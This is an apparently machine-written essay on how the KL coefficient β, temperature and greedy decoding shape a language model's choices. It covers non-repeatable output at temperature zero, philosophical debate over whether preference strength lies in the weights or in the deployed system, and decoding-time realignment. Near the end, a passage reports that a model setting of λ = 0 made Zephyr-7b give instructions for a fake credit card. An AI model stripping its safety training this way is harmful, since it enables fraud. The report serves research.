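With several steps, β can affect greedy choices even when the reference model has no leaning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and show what the logits of a model trained in this way represent. Up to a constant, a token's logit is its soft Q-value divided by β. The soft Q-value is

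Q(token) = reward now + β log π₀(token) + V(next state)

and V, the soft value of a state, is β log Σ exp(Q/β), summed over the tokens available there. When several actions are about equally good, V is higher than the Q-value of any one of them, because training rewarded the policy for spreading its choices.

Suppose an agent is trained with an entropy bonus and no reference term. Its first move leads either to a fork, where two actions are worth 0.8 each, or to a state with a single action worth 1.0. With β = 0.5, the fork has a soft value of 0.8 + 0.5 × log 2, or 1.15, which is more than the other state's 1.0. Under greedy decoding, the agent therefore goes to the fork, takes one of the two actions and collects 0.8. With β = 0.1, the fork's soft value is only 0.87, so the agent avoids it and collects 1.0. The agent's choice switches at β = 0.2/log 2, about 0.29.

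At β = 0.5, the logits include credit for a random choice at the fork. Greedy decoding (T = 0) removes the randomness but not the credit, so the agent gets less reward than it could have.

This example depends on an entropy bonus. If the training penalty were instead a KL divergence from a reference that is uniform over the actions available in each state, the fork would be worth exactly 0.8 at any β. The two forms of training are equivalent only when every state offers the same number of actions. Language models meet that condition because their vocabulary is the same at every step, but answers of different lengths still accumulate different totals.

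An ordinary KL penalty leaves a trace of its own. If the reward comes at the end of the answer, substituting the equations into one another gives

V = β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations)

The soft value is close to the best reward the reference model can reach from that point when β is small, and close to the average reward when β is large. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two openings. Every continuation of the steady opening earns 0.8, while the mixed opening has two equally likely continuations that earn 1.2 and 0. The steady opening has a soft value of 0.8 at any β, but the mixed opening's soft value is 0.90 at β = 0.5 and 0.69 at β = 2. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the mixed opening at β = 0.5, and goes on to earn 1.2, but chooses the steady opening at β = 2.

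The same mechanism explains the X and Y answers of the previous section. The reward-to-noise ratio favoured the Y answer over each X answer by 1.90, but X had ten endings, which added log 10, or 2.30, to its logit. Greedy decoding therefore opens with X and never gives Y, the highest-reward answer. If the developer had used a β one fifth smaller, the ratio would have been 2.37, which is more than 2.30, and greedy decoding would have opened with Y. Y maximises r(y) + β log π₀(y) and is the most probable complete answer in both cases, but decoding token by token produces it only with the smaller β.

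### Ties

If two options earn the same reward, their reward-to-noise ratio is zero and their odds stay at the reference odds for every β. For example, if a reference model writes one of two correct proofs 90% of the time and the other 10%, training leaves that split unchanged, even as β goes to zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists equal rewards, along with a small β, among the common settings in which the training target itself tends to be concentrated.

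If a model writes one of two proofs 90% of the time when sampling, greedy decoding makes it write that proof every time, even though the reward favoured neither. A model's choice can therefore be perfectly consistent even when its reward-to-noise ratio is zero.

Ties are more complicated in longer tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues built a task with three states, two actions and a uniform reference in which both actions are optimal at the start. As β vanished, the policy learned by ordinary entropy-regularised training settled on one action rather than choosing each half the time. The difference in soft value between the two actions shrinks roughly in proportion to β, but the policy depends on that difference divided by β, so future randomness still affects the odds in the limit. They prove that, for finite tasks like this one, the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total KL penalty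 over the task.

Their method gets the even split by using two coefficients. It calculates soft values with one and acts on those values with a larger one, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger must go to zero as both shrink. The limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. With a uniform reference, this is the same as training at a small β and then decoding at a high temperature. For example, if the acting coefficient is 0.1 and the other is its square, the equivalent settings are β = 0.01 and T = 10. Greedy decoding instead lowers T while β stays fixed, so even a slight advantage from future randomness makes the choice certain.

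Two logits can also tie when the rewards differ. In the 0.1/0.9 example this happens at β = 1/log 9, where the difference in reward offsets the difference in the reference model's log-probabilities. Softmax sampling then picks each option half the time at every temperature above zero. A greedy routine needs a rule for breaking the tie, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, so here it differs from the zero-temperature limit of softmax sampling. Exact ties should be rare among real numbers, but computers store logits with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different logits can round to the same value.

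### Temperature zero on real servers

Rounding also means that text generated at temperature zero is often not repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports asking Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

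The underlying cause is that the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the terms are added. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so a different order produces slightly different logits.

A user who sends the same prompt twice may get different logits because of other people's traffic. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, and that order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed, is not the main cause. The operations that produce a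 language model's logits generally don't depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave results identical down to the last bit.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect with a smaller Qwen model, using greedy decoding to run one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58. One prompt is too few to tell how often this happens, but the result shows that a larger batch doesn't always cause a larger change. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because greedy decoding makes no random draw for the seed to control, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

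These differences affect which token is chosen only when the top two logits are very close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A change in the last bit can then reverse their order. Once a token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers can become very different.

The 992-to-8 split reflects how often the server's load led to one rounding rather than the other, and a different load could have changed it without any change to the weights. Reading the split as a choice probability would therefore be a mistake, even though the resulting log odds of 4.8 would be plausible for a fairly strong preference at T = 1. The size of the rounding errors depends on the hardware, the number format and the kernels, not on the developer's choice of rewards and β.

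A flip does show that the two logits were nearly equal. That is a fact about the trained model, but the logits depend on both the reference term and the reward term. They can be nearly equal because the gaps in both terms were tiny, or because a large reward gap cancelled a large reference gap in the opposite direction. We can't distinguish these cases from the frequency of flips.

Rounding affects sampling at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across graphics chips, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Errors of roughly equal size in the logits would produce this pattern. Under the softmax function, a small error in the gap between two logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the error, which is 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as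 at p = 0.99. The steadiness near 0 and 1 therefore doesn't show that the model computes its strong preferences more accurately.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. The new kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later in 2025, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, added these kernels to it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% in the original test.

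*LLM-42* (2026) avoids most of the rewriting. It adapts speculative decoding, a technique that drafts tokens quickly and then checks them, so that only requests that need repeatable output require extra computation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) went further and formally defined determinism. With the model and deployment configuration fixed, the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must give logits that match to the last bit. They built a serving engine and formally verified it against this definition. They say the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, lack such verification. On workloads that consist mostly of generating text, their engine ran about as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode.

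The SGLang fix also lets a user set a seed for each request, which makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero. A model at T = 1 with a fixed seed is deterministic, but varying the seed over many requests still lets someone estimate the odds between two options. At T = 0, changing the seed has no effect on the output. The cardinal information is lost because the operator has divided the logits by a number approaching zero, and it stays lost even on a server whose greedy output varies between requests.

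## The view that the ratio is a fact about the trained weights

Greedy decoding discards the size of the gap between two logits, but the network computes that gap before decoding starts. Given the same prompt, the bank's copy of the model and the games studio's copy produce the same logits, apart from rounding. This supports the view that the strength of a preference lies in the weights and that temperature only affects how visible it is.

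### Recovering the trained gap

When each option is a single token, sampling at temperature T divides the log odds by T, so anyone who knows T can recover the original log odds by multiplying by T. The table shows this calculation for the worked case with a uniform reference model, where the trained gap is 2.

| T | Probability of the better option | Log odds | Log odds × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
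| 1 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

An observer who also has the reference model can subtract its log odds from the gap to get the reward-to-noise ratio. In the example where the reference model gave the better option, A, a probability of 0.1, sampling at T = 0.5 gives A log odds of −0.39. Multiplying by 0.5 gives the gap, −0.20, and subtracting the reference log odds of −2.20 gives 2.00, the ratio the developer trained in. The calculation works even though the model chooses A only 40% of the time.

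At T = 0 there are no odds to multiply. On this view, an operator who sets T to zero hides the gap from people who see only the choices, but doesn't change its size.

### Softmax sampling as random utility

Economists have long separated preference from noise in a similar way. In a random utility model, each option has a systematic utility and a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model of 1972 gives the shocks a Gumbel distribution. The result of Buchanan and Foster described above means that softmax sampling is exactly this model, with the logits as the systematic utilities and T as the scale of the shock:

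U(i) = z(i) + T · ε(i)

The proof starts from the fact that a standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Token i has the highest total if every other shock ε(j) is below ε(i) + [z(i) − z(j)]/T. For a fixed ε(i), the probability that this happens is the product of the probabilities for each other token j. Averaging this product over ε(i), with the substitution t = exp(−ε(i)), gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp([z(j) − z(i)]/T) over the whole vocabulary. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax probability of token i.

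In the worked case, A's logit is 2 higher than B's. At T = 1 the model picks B only when B's shock exceeds A's by more than 2, which happens 12% of the time. At T = 0.5 the logit gap is still 2, but the shocks count for half as much, so B's has to exceed A's by more than 4, which happens 1.8% of the time.

An economist who studies commuters sees only who takes the bus and who drives. She has to estimate the systematic utilities from those choices, and her estimates depend on the distribution she assumes for the shocks. Buchanan and Foster say that researchers can observe the index of a language model with downloadable weights instead of inferring it, because a single run of the network outputs the logits. They read the logits before the division by T, so the temperature affects neither the estimate nor its precision.

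The shock also has a different source in a language model, where it comes from a random number generator outside the network. In a person, it stands for whatever the economist failed to measure, which may include parts of the person's preferences. This difference is a good reason to attribute the systematic part to the network and the noise to the sampler.

The proof works for any system that feeds scores into a softmax, so it isn't a reason to call the systematic part a utility. A network that has learned only English spelling has a much higher logit for "u" than for "x" after the letter "q", and by the same reasoning it would have a utility for "u". Buchanan and Foster therefore add an assumption: each logit equals the option's utility times a positive constant κ, plus a term that is the same for every token at that point in the text. They also assume that κ is the same for every prompt.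 They test whether a model's choices are consistent with stable preferences, because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Some models fail part of the test, including the part with the inferior third portfolio.

The logits also reflect the reference model's probabilities, which is why B has the higher logit in the 0.1/0.9 example although A earned the higher reward. The agent slightly prefers B if the logits are its utilities, but it prefers A by 2 if the reward-to-noise ratio measures preference. The logits describe what the agent is disposed to do, and the ratio describes how much the reward contributed to that disposition. Anyone who thinks preference strength is a fact about the weights still has to choose between these two measures, and calculating the ratio also requires the reference model's weights.

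### Masks and antidotes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a theory that treats a desire as a disposition to act. If that theory is right, decoding might hide a desire without removing it. Philosophers have studied the same possibility in simpler cases. On the simplest analysis of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which someone packs a fragile glass so carefully that it wouldn't break if struck. The glass still seems just as fragile, which is why it needs the packing.

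Johnston calls the packing a "masker", and Bird calls it an "antidote". In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) distinguishes antidotes from finks. A fink removes the physical basis of a disposition before the disposition can take effect, as when a sorcerer's spell changes the structure of a vase the moment someone strikes it. An antidote leaves that basis alone and changes the surrounding conditions. For example, a drug might alter the body so that a poison no longer kills, without changing the poison.

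By this test, low temperature is an antidote, because setting T to zero leaves every logit in place and changes only how an output is chosen from them. Software that rewrote the weights whenever a certain prompt arrived would be a fink, because it would change the logits. A model whose logit for A is 2 higher than its logit for B is disposed to choose B about one time in eight. Greedy decoding keeps it from ever choosing B but leaves the disposition intact, just as packing foam keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

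Greedy decoding can also make a slight preference look strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, at T = 0 a model with a tiny logit gap chooses the favoured option every time, but if the disposition is in the weights, its preference is still slight.

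According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold instead that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Someone who agrees about every logit could likewise say that the bank's model has no disposition to choose B, only a disposition to choose B one time in eight when sampled at T = 1.

Bird objects to writing the absence of antidotes into a disposition, mainly because nobody could list all the possible antidotes and because the rewritten disposition explains less. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but not to snake venom. If a cobra kills someone who has taken dimercaprol, the fact that the venom is poisonous explains the death. A disposition to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison doesn't explain it, because this victim had taken one.

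The objection about listing is weak for decoding because an operator's settings fit in a few lines of a configuration file. The objection about explanation is stronger because a disposition to choose A 88% of the time at T = 1 doesn't explain why the model chooses A 98% of the time at T = 0.5. The logit gap of 2 explains both figures and can be used to calculate the figure at any other temperature.

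Whether greedy decoding counts as a mask also depends on what the agent is. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The bank's weights and the studio's weights are exact duplicates, so on his view they have the same dispositions. But if the agent is the weights together with the decoding software, the two agents are not duplicates, and Lewis's principle does not settle whether they have the same dispositions.

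Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, make this more pressing. They discuss what makes it true that someone follows one rule, such as addition, rather than another that fits all their past answers. One proposed solution is that the person is disposed to add, and that something masks this disposition when they make a mistake. Handfield and Bird reject this solution because at least some of the interfering dispositions are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent.

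A toy maker could burn a set of weights and a greedy decoder onto a single chip. If the agent is the whole toy, the decoder's interference is permanent and internal, so philosophers who deny that a mask can be intrinsic would say the toy has no masked disposition to choose B. The bank can change its temperature with a keystroke, so its greedy decoding is more like packing foam, which can be removed. The issue isn't settled, because other philosophers argue that a mask can be intrinsic.

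The comparison with glass has a weakness even if the agent is the weights. Unpacked glass breaks when struck, but a network without decoding software only outputs a list of numbers and makes no choice. Every choice requires some decoding setting, so nothing in the weights makes T = 1 equivalent to the unpacked glass and T = 0 equivalent to adding foam. Many philosophers define fragility as a disposition to break when struck under standard conditions, and someone would have to decide which temperature is standard for a language model.

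David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer an alternative, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that avoids naming standard conditions. On their account, one object is more disposed than another to break when struck if it would break in a greater proportion of the possible cases. For a model with a gap of 2, the proportion depends on the temperatures in those cases. If half are at T = 1 and half at T = 0, it chooses A in 94% of them. If half are at T = 1 and half at T = 2, it chooses A in 81%. A gap of 3 gives a stronger disposition to choose A than a gap of 2 in any mixture that includes a temperature above zero, but the degree of each disposition depends on the mixture.

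### Models and chatbots

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that these require both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations but inconclusive evidence for the dispositions. They discuss models and chatbots together, but tend to think that questions about representation concern the language model first, while questions about action concern the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it.

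Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would store its standing representations, and that the activity a prompt triggers would carry its passing ones. For beliefs, this fits the view that the facts are in the weights. Desires are harder to place there because they require dispositions to act, and the chatbot that has those dispositions includes a sampler as well as the weights.

How much this matters depends on the theory of desire. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system's desires are the goals that best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal states. The bank's chatbot and the studio's behave differently, so an interpretationist could say that their desires differ in strength. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a desire requires an internal state with the right causal role, and they could look for preference strength in the logits.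 But at T = 0 the size of a logit gap has no effect on what the model does. Its only causal role is that it would make a difference if someone raised the temperature.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem may be that slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The weights determine a logit gap for each prompt, so there may be no single gap for a pair of outcomes, even at a fixed temperature. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess in one conversation and writing poetry in another is two agents with different desires. The ratio would then be a fact about the weights and a prompt together.

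Alternatively, a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the varied behaviour. A single preference strength could then exist, but it would be the strength of the desire to please, not of a preference between the options in the prompt. Coding agents make plans and revise them when tests fail, which Goldstein and Levinstein call striking new evidence about action. They add that users supply the goals, and leave the question open.

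### The rescaling objection

Suppose one model gives A and B logits of 4 and 2, and a second gives them logits of 8 and 4. If an operator runs the first at T = 1 and the second at T = 2, both choose A 88% of the time. Someone could make the second model from the first by doubling the numbers in the network's final layer, which in a standard design doubles every logit. If the second model then ran at twice the first's temperature, the two would give any text the same probability.

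| Logits of A and B | Logit gap | Probability of A, T = 1 | Probability of A, T = 2 | Probability of A, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 8 and 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Knowing T doesn't help to compare the two models. Multiplying the log odds by T gives 2 for the first model and 4 for the second, which the logits already show. At any shared temperature the second model chooses A more often, but nothing in either set of weights shows that the two should share a temperature. This problem is similar to the one with the unit of reward. Multiplying all the logits and T by the same constant leaves behaviour unchanged, so the weights don't fix a reward-to-noise ratio until someone specifies a temperature.

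Buchanan and Foster point out that nobody can separate κ from T without knowing T, because in their equations, too, sampled choices reveal only κ divided by T. Even someone who knows T can't separate κ from the strength of the preference using a single choice between two options.

This isn't a problem for their project because they want to measure risk aversion. In their portfolio task, an option's utility is its expected return minus a risk coefficient times its average squared return. The logit gap therefore changes by κ for each unit of difference in expected return, and by −κ times the risk coefficient for each unit of difference in average squared return. Dividing one slope by the other cancels κ. When they trained a model towards a target attitude to risk, they could choose κ for numerical reasons, and tried values of 1, 2 and 4.

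Changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same number, so the weights alone can determine how strong one preference is relative to another in the same model. The absolute size of a gap and any comparison between models also depend on the temperature. Buchanan and Foster estimated a κ for one of Google's models nearly forty times as large as for one of Meta's, but running the Meta model at a temperature of about 0.026 would cancel the difference.

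A defender can reply that training designated a temperature. During reinforcement learning, the developer samples from the model at some temperature and calculates the KL penalty from the probabilities at that temperature. If the training temperature is T₀, the optimum has a logit gap of

z(A) − z(B) = T₀ × ( log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β )

In the theory, T₀ is normally 1, which is also the temperature at which pretraining usually compares a model's predictions with real text. With a uniform reference, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, training at T₀ = 1 gives a logit gap of 2, and training at T₀ = 2 gives a logit gap of 4. Dividing each logit gap by its training temperature gives a ratio of 2 for both. If the two models in the table were trained this way, their preferences are equally strong.

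But the training temperature isn't in the weights. With the same rewards and reference, training at T₀ = 2 with β = 1 gives a logit gap of 2, as does training at T₀ = 1 with β = 0.5. The two runs could produce identical files, even though the ratio would be 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and no one could tell from the files which was which. The ratio would then be a fact about how the weights were trained.

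A model can have definite logit gaps that no ratio of reward to β produced. Buchanan and Foster gave a model a new attitude to risk by adjusting its weights until the logit gaps matched targets calculated from a utility function. They didn't reward sampled answers or apply a KL penalty.

The appeal to history is also hard to combine with the masking argument. If exact duplicates share their dispositions, as Lewis claims, but can have different ratios because their histories differ, then the ratio isn't a disposition. Someone who defends both arguments has to give up Lewis's principle or find another account of what greedy decoding masks.

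Goldstein and Levinstein discuss teleosemantic theories, on which what an internal state represents depends on the selective process that produced it, and they argue that training qualifies as such a process. If history can determine what a state represents, perhaps it can also determine the unit in which the state registers preference. Similarly, a map without a scale shows that one road is twice as long as another, but you need the surveyor's records to find their lengths in kilometres. On this version of the view, the ratio would still be a fact about the model, but it would depend on the model's training history as well as its weights.

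### Choices that follow reasoning

The argument so far concerns choices a model makes in one token. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the default preference a model has before it reasons. They leave open whether that preference persists when the model deliberates first.

After a model has reasoned, the logits for its answer mostly reflect what it has just written. Suppose a model's reasoning ends by recommending A in 88% of runs and B in 12%, and the final logits favour whichever option it recommended by 10. The log odds of A across runs are only about 2, even though the logit gap in each run is 10. That gap shows how reliably the answer follows the reasoning, and is a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers one outcome.

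Multiplying by T can also fail. For example, a model might check three considerations and answer A only if all three favour it. Each check is a single token that independently favours A with probability 0.7 at T = 1.

| T | Each check favours A | Model answers A | Log odds of A | Log odds × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −1.26 | −2.52 |

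The logit gap at each check is 0.85 at every temperature. But multiplying the log odds of the final answer by T gives a different number in each row, and that number changes sign between T = 0.5 and T = 1. An observer who knows T but sees only the answers can't recover the odds at T = 1.

A small version of this problem arises even without reasoning. Vocabularies often contain several tokens for one letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add the probabilities of all the variants, which is equivalent to giving the option a single logit of T · log Σ exp(z/T). Two variants with the same logit z are then equivalent to one with logit z + T · log 2, so the option's supposed utility rises with the temperature.

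If the reward depends only on the final answer, the ratio is still well defined for outcomes. At the training optimum, the probability of each response that ends in A is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r(A)/β) and then normalized. Summing over all the lines of reasoning that lead to A leaves this factor unchanged, and the same is true for B. The log odds of the two outcomes, minus the reference model's log odds, therefore equal the reward gap divided by β, however long the reasoning is. This holds when the model samples every token at the training temperature. At other temperatures, the sum over lines of reasoning no longer factors this way.

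## The view that the ratio belongs to the deployed system

The trained ratio is hard to recover from answers that follow reasoning. This gives some support to a different view, that preference strength is a fact about the whole system that acts, including the weights, the decoding software and the settings the operator chose.

### What makes the choices

A network makes no choices without decoding software, so if desires are dispositions to act, it is natural to attribute them to the combined system of network and software.

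Interpretationism, one of several theories of desire, supports this view most directly. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has attitudes such as beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They discuss it while asking whether language models are merely cultural technologies that pass on human meaning, as photocopiers do. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, in sharp contrast to views on which attitudes require consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

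Behaviour is what happens after decoding, so an interpreter who observed the studio's chatbot and the bank's without knowing that they share weights would probably attribute a mild preference to the first and a strong or absolute one to the second.

This view also avoids the rescaling objection. If preference strength belongs to the deployed system, doubling both a model's logits and its sampling temperature leaves that strength unchanged.

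Theories that require internal representations can also count states stored outside the weights as desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. One of these is Jerry Fodor's, which requires sentence-like representations in a "language of thought". They argue that a language agent meets this requirement because its language of thought is English. The surrounding software stores the agent's goals as ordinary sentences, so an operator can delete a goal without changing the weights. They allow that psychofunctionalists, who model mental states closely on human psychology, may not accept that language agents have desires. Even on Fodor's account, a stored sentence about planning a party does not include a number for how much the agent wants the party.

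### Which system has the preference

"The deployed system" could refer to several things. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by ascribing that desire to it, whether or not it has a mind. He takes these quasi-agents to be virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware.

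Beckmann and Butlin review his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). A model, meaning an architecture plus weights, is an abstract object that may never run. It doesn't change during a conversation. When it does run, its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of desires fits all of it.

Hardware is a poor candidate for the deployed system because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, while one chip may process many conversations at once. If the bank's and the studio's requests run together on one chip at different temperatures, the chip also has no single deployed ratio.

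A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before, because a service may switch models partway through. Either fits the deployed-system view fairly well, since an operator usually keeps the same temperature throughout a conversation.

But an operator can change the temperature between two messages. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 2 between two options, and the operator lowers T from 1 to 0.1. The model and the conversation are the same, so on either account there seems to be one agent before and after. The odds in favor of the higher-logit option rise from 7.4:1 to about 485 million:1. A defender of the deployed-system view must either accept that the agent's preference became ten times as strong in log odds, or add decoding settings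 to the conditions for being the same agent.

Beckmann and Butlin's own argument for virtual instances makes that addition look artificial. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he considers too little for a persisting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores vectors for every token it processes and reads them later through its attention layers. At token 101, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, draws on 64,000 of these connections (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The sampler passes on only one token. That token affects everything that follows, because the network continues from the text it receives. But if an agent persists because of the stored vectors, the sampler contributes very little to its continuity.

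Interpretationism doesn't clearly favour dividing agents by temperature either. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour an interpreter can predict from coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They agree with Chalmers that a whole model fails this test, which is a reason to divide by conversation. But an interpreter can predict the choices of both the bank's chatbot and the studio's from a single logit gap and each chatbot's temperature. The interpreter could therefore ascribe one preference to both and treat temperature as a known condition, as we treat tiredness when explaining someone's mistakes.

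So interpretationism gives a good reason to ascribe preferences to the system that acts, but equating the strength of those preferences with the odds in the deployed policy requires a further argument.

### Resetting β after training

The best technical argument for the deployed-system view is that an operator can change the effect of β. Ordinary temperature is a poor substitute for β because it also rescales the reference model's log-probabilities. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that changes the effect of β without rescaling those log-probabilities.

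Their proof starts from the trained optimum, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). A model trained with a coefficient of β/λ, where λ is any positive number, would have the optimum

π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one

The equation for the model already trained shows that exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π₀(y) times a constant. Substituting this into the expression for the other model gives

π(y; β/λ) ∝ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)]^λ = π(y)^λ · π₀(y)^(1−λ)

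The constant cancels in the rescaling, so models trained with the same reward and reference but different values of β are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one of the trained models. The rewards don't appear on the right-hand side, so the operator can work from the two models without knowing the rewards or β.

As with whole-answer cooling, calculating the mixture exactly over complete responses is infeasible. Liu and colleagues instead apply it one token at a time, where it becomes a weighted sum of logits. If h is the trained model's list of logits and h₀ the reference model's, their method samples from

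softmax( λh + (1 − λ)h₀ )

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained model, to smaller values of β. The results below are for the running example, where the reference model gives the higher-reward option A a probability of 0.1 and training used β = 0.5.

| λ | Equivalent β | Log odds of A | Probability of A |
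|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.05 | +17.80 | all but about 2 in 100 million |

These match what retraining would give. An operator can also divide the combined logits by T to control the influence of the reward and the reference model independently.

When an answer has several tokens, scaling the logits at each token can give different results from retraining. In the earlier example, every continuation of a steady opening earns 0.8, while a mixed opening leads with equal probability to 1.2 or 0 under the reference model. Suppose a developer trains at β = 2 and an operator sets λ = 4 to imitate β = 0.5. A model retrained at β = 0.5 would choose the mixed opening 55% of the time, but the operator's version chooses it 44% of the time. The logits for the openings reflect how valuable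 each one was to a policy trained at β = 2, and multiplying them by 4 doesn't recalculate those values. The two versions agree on the choice after the mixed opening because no further choices follow it.

The method can also succeed where lowering the temperature fails. In the example with ten X answers and one Y answer, sampling each token at T = 0.5 reduced the share of the highest-reward answer from 0.40 to 0.31. Setting λ = 2 raises it to 0.82, the same share that retraining with half the β would produce. All the X answers earn the same reward, so the trained and reference models assign the same probabilities to what follows X, and the method introduces no error there.

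Liu and colleagues tested how close the approximation is in practice. In one experiment, they trained a small model to summarise news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries with a length between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. They trained it at β = 0.1, then varied λ and compared its results with those of models retrained at the corresponding values of β. The rewards were comparable across the range, and the lengths had similar distributions. The summaries got worse as the reward for length rose.

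A larger experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on preference data. It again started from β = 0.1 and used λ values of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. A Google model judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for λ above 1. At some values of λ above 1, the realigned models beat the original model, which suggested that the original β had been too large, and retraining confirmed this.

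They also applied the method to Zephyr-7b, a chat model whose creators published versions from before and after preference training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6, it declined to condone crime but offered a general overview. At λ = 1, it advised against the idea, and at λ = 10, it refused in garbled sentences. In another test, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments without adding new claims. It invented claims at λ = 0.011, followed the list at λ = 2, and copied the arguments word for word with stray fragments of text at λ = 5.

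Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the two models' weights takes less time and memory but performs worse. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, instead build the control into one model. They add an adapter near the input that initially leaves its input unchanged. Each input then goes through both the original layer and the adapter, and the system blends the resulting logits in a proportion the operator chooses. This let a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had always thought at length think either briefly or at length. When they encouraged deeper reasoning, it did better than the original. They also blended logits during training, which cut a smaller reasoning model's token use by 54.63% with no loss of performance. A competing model had cut token use by 33.86%.

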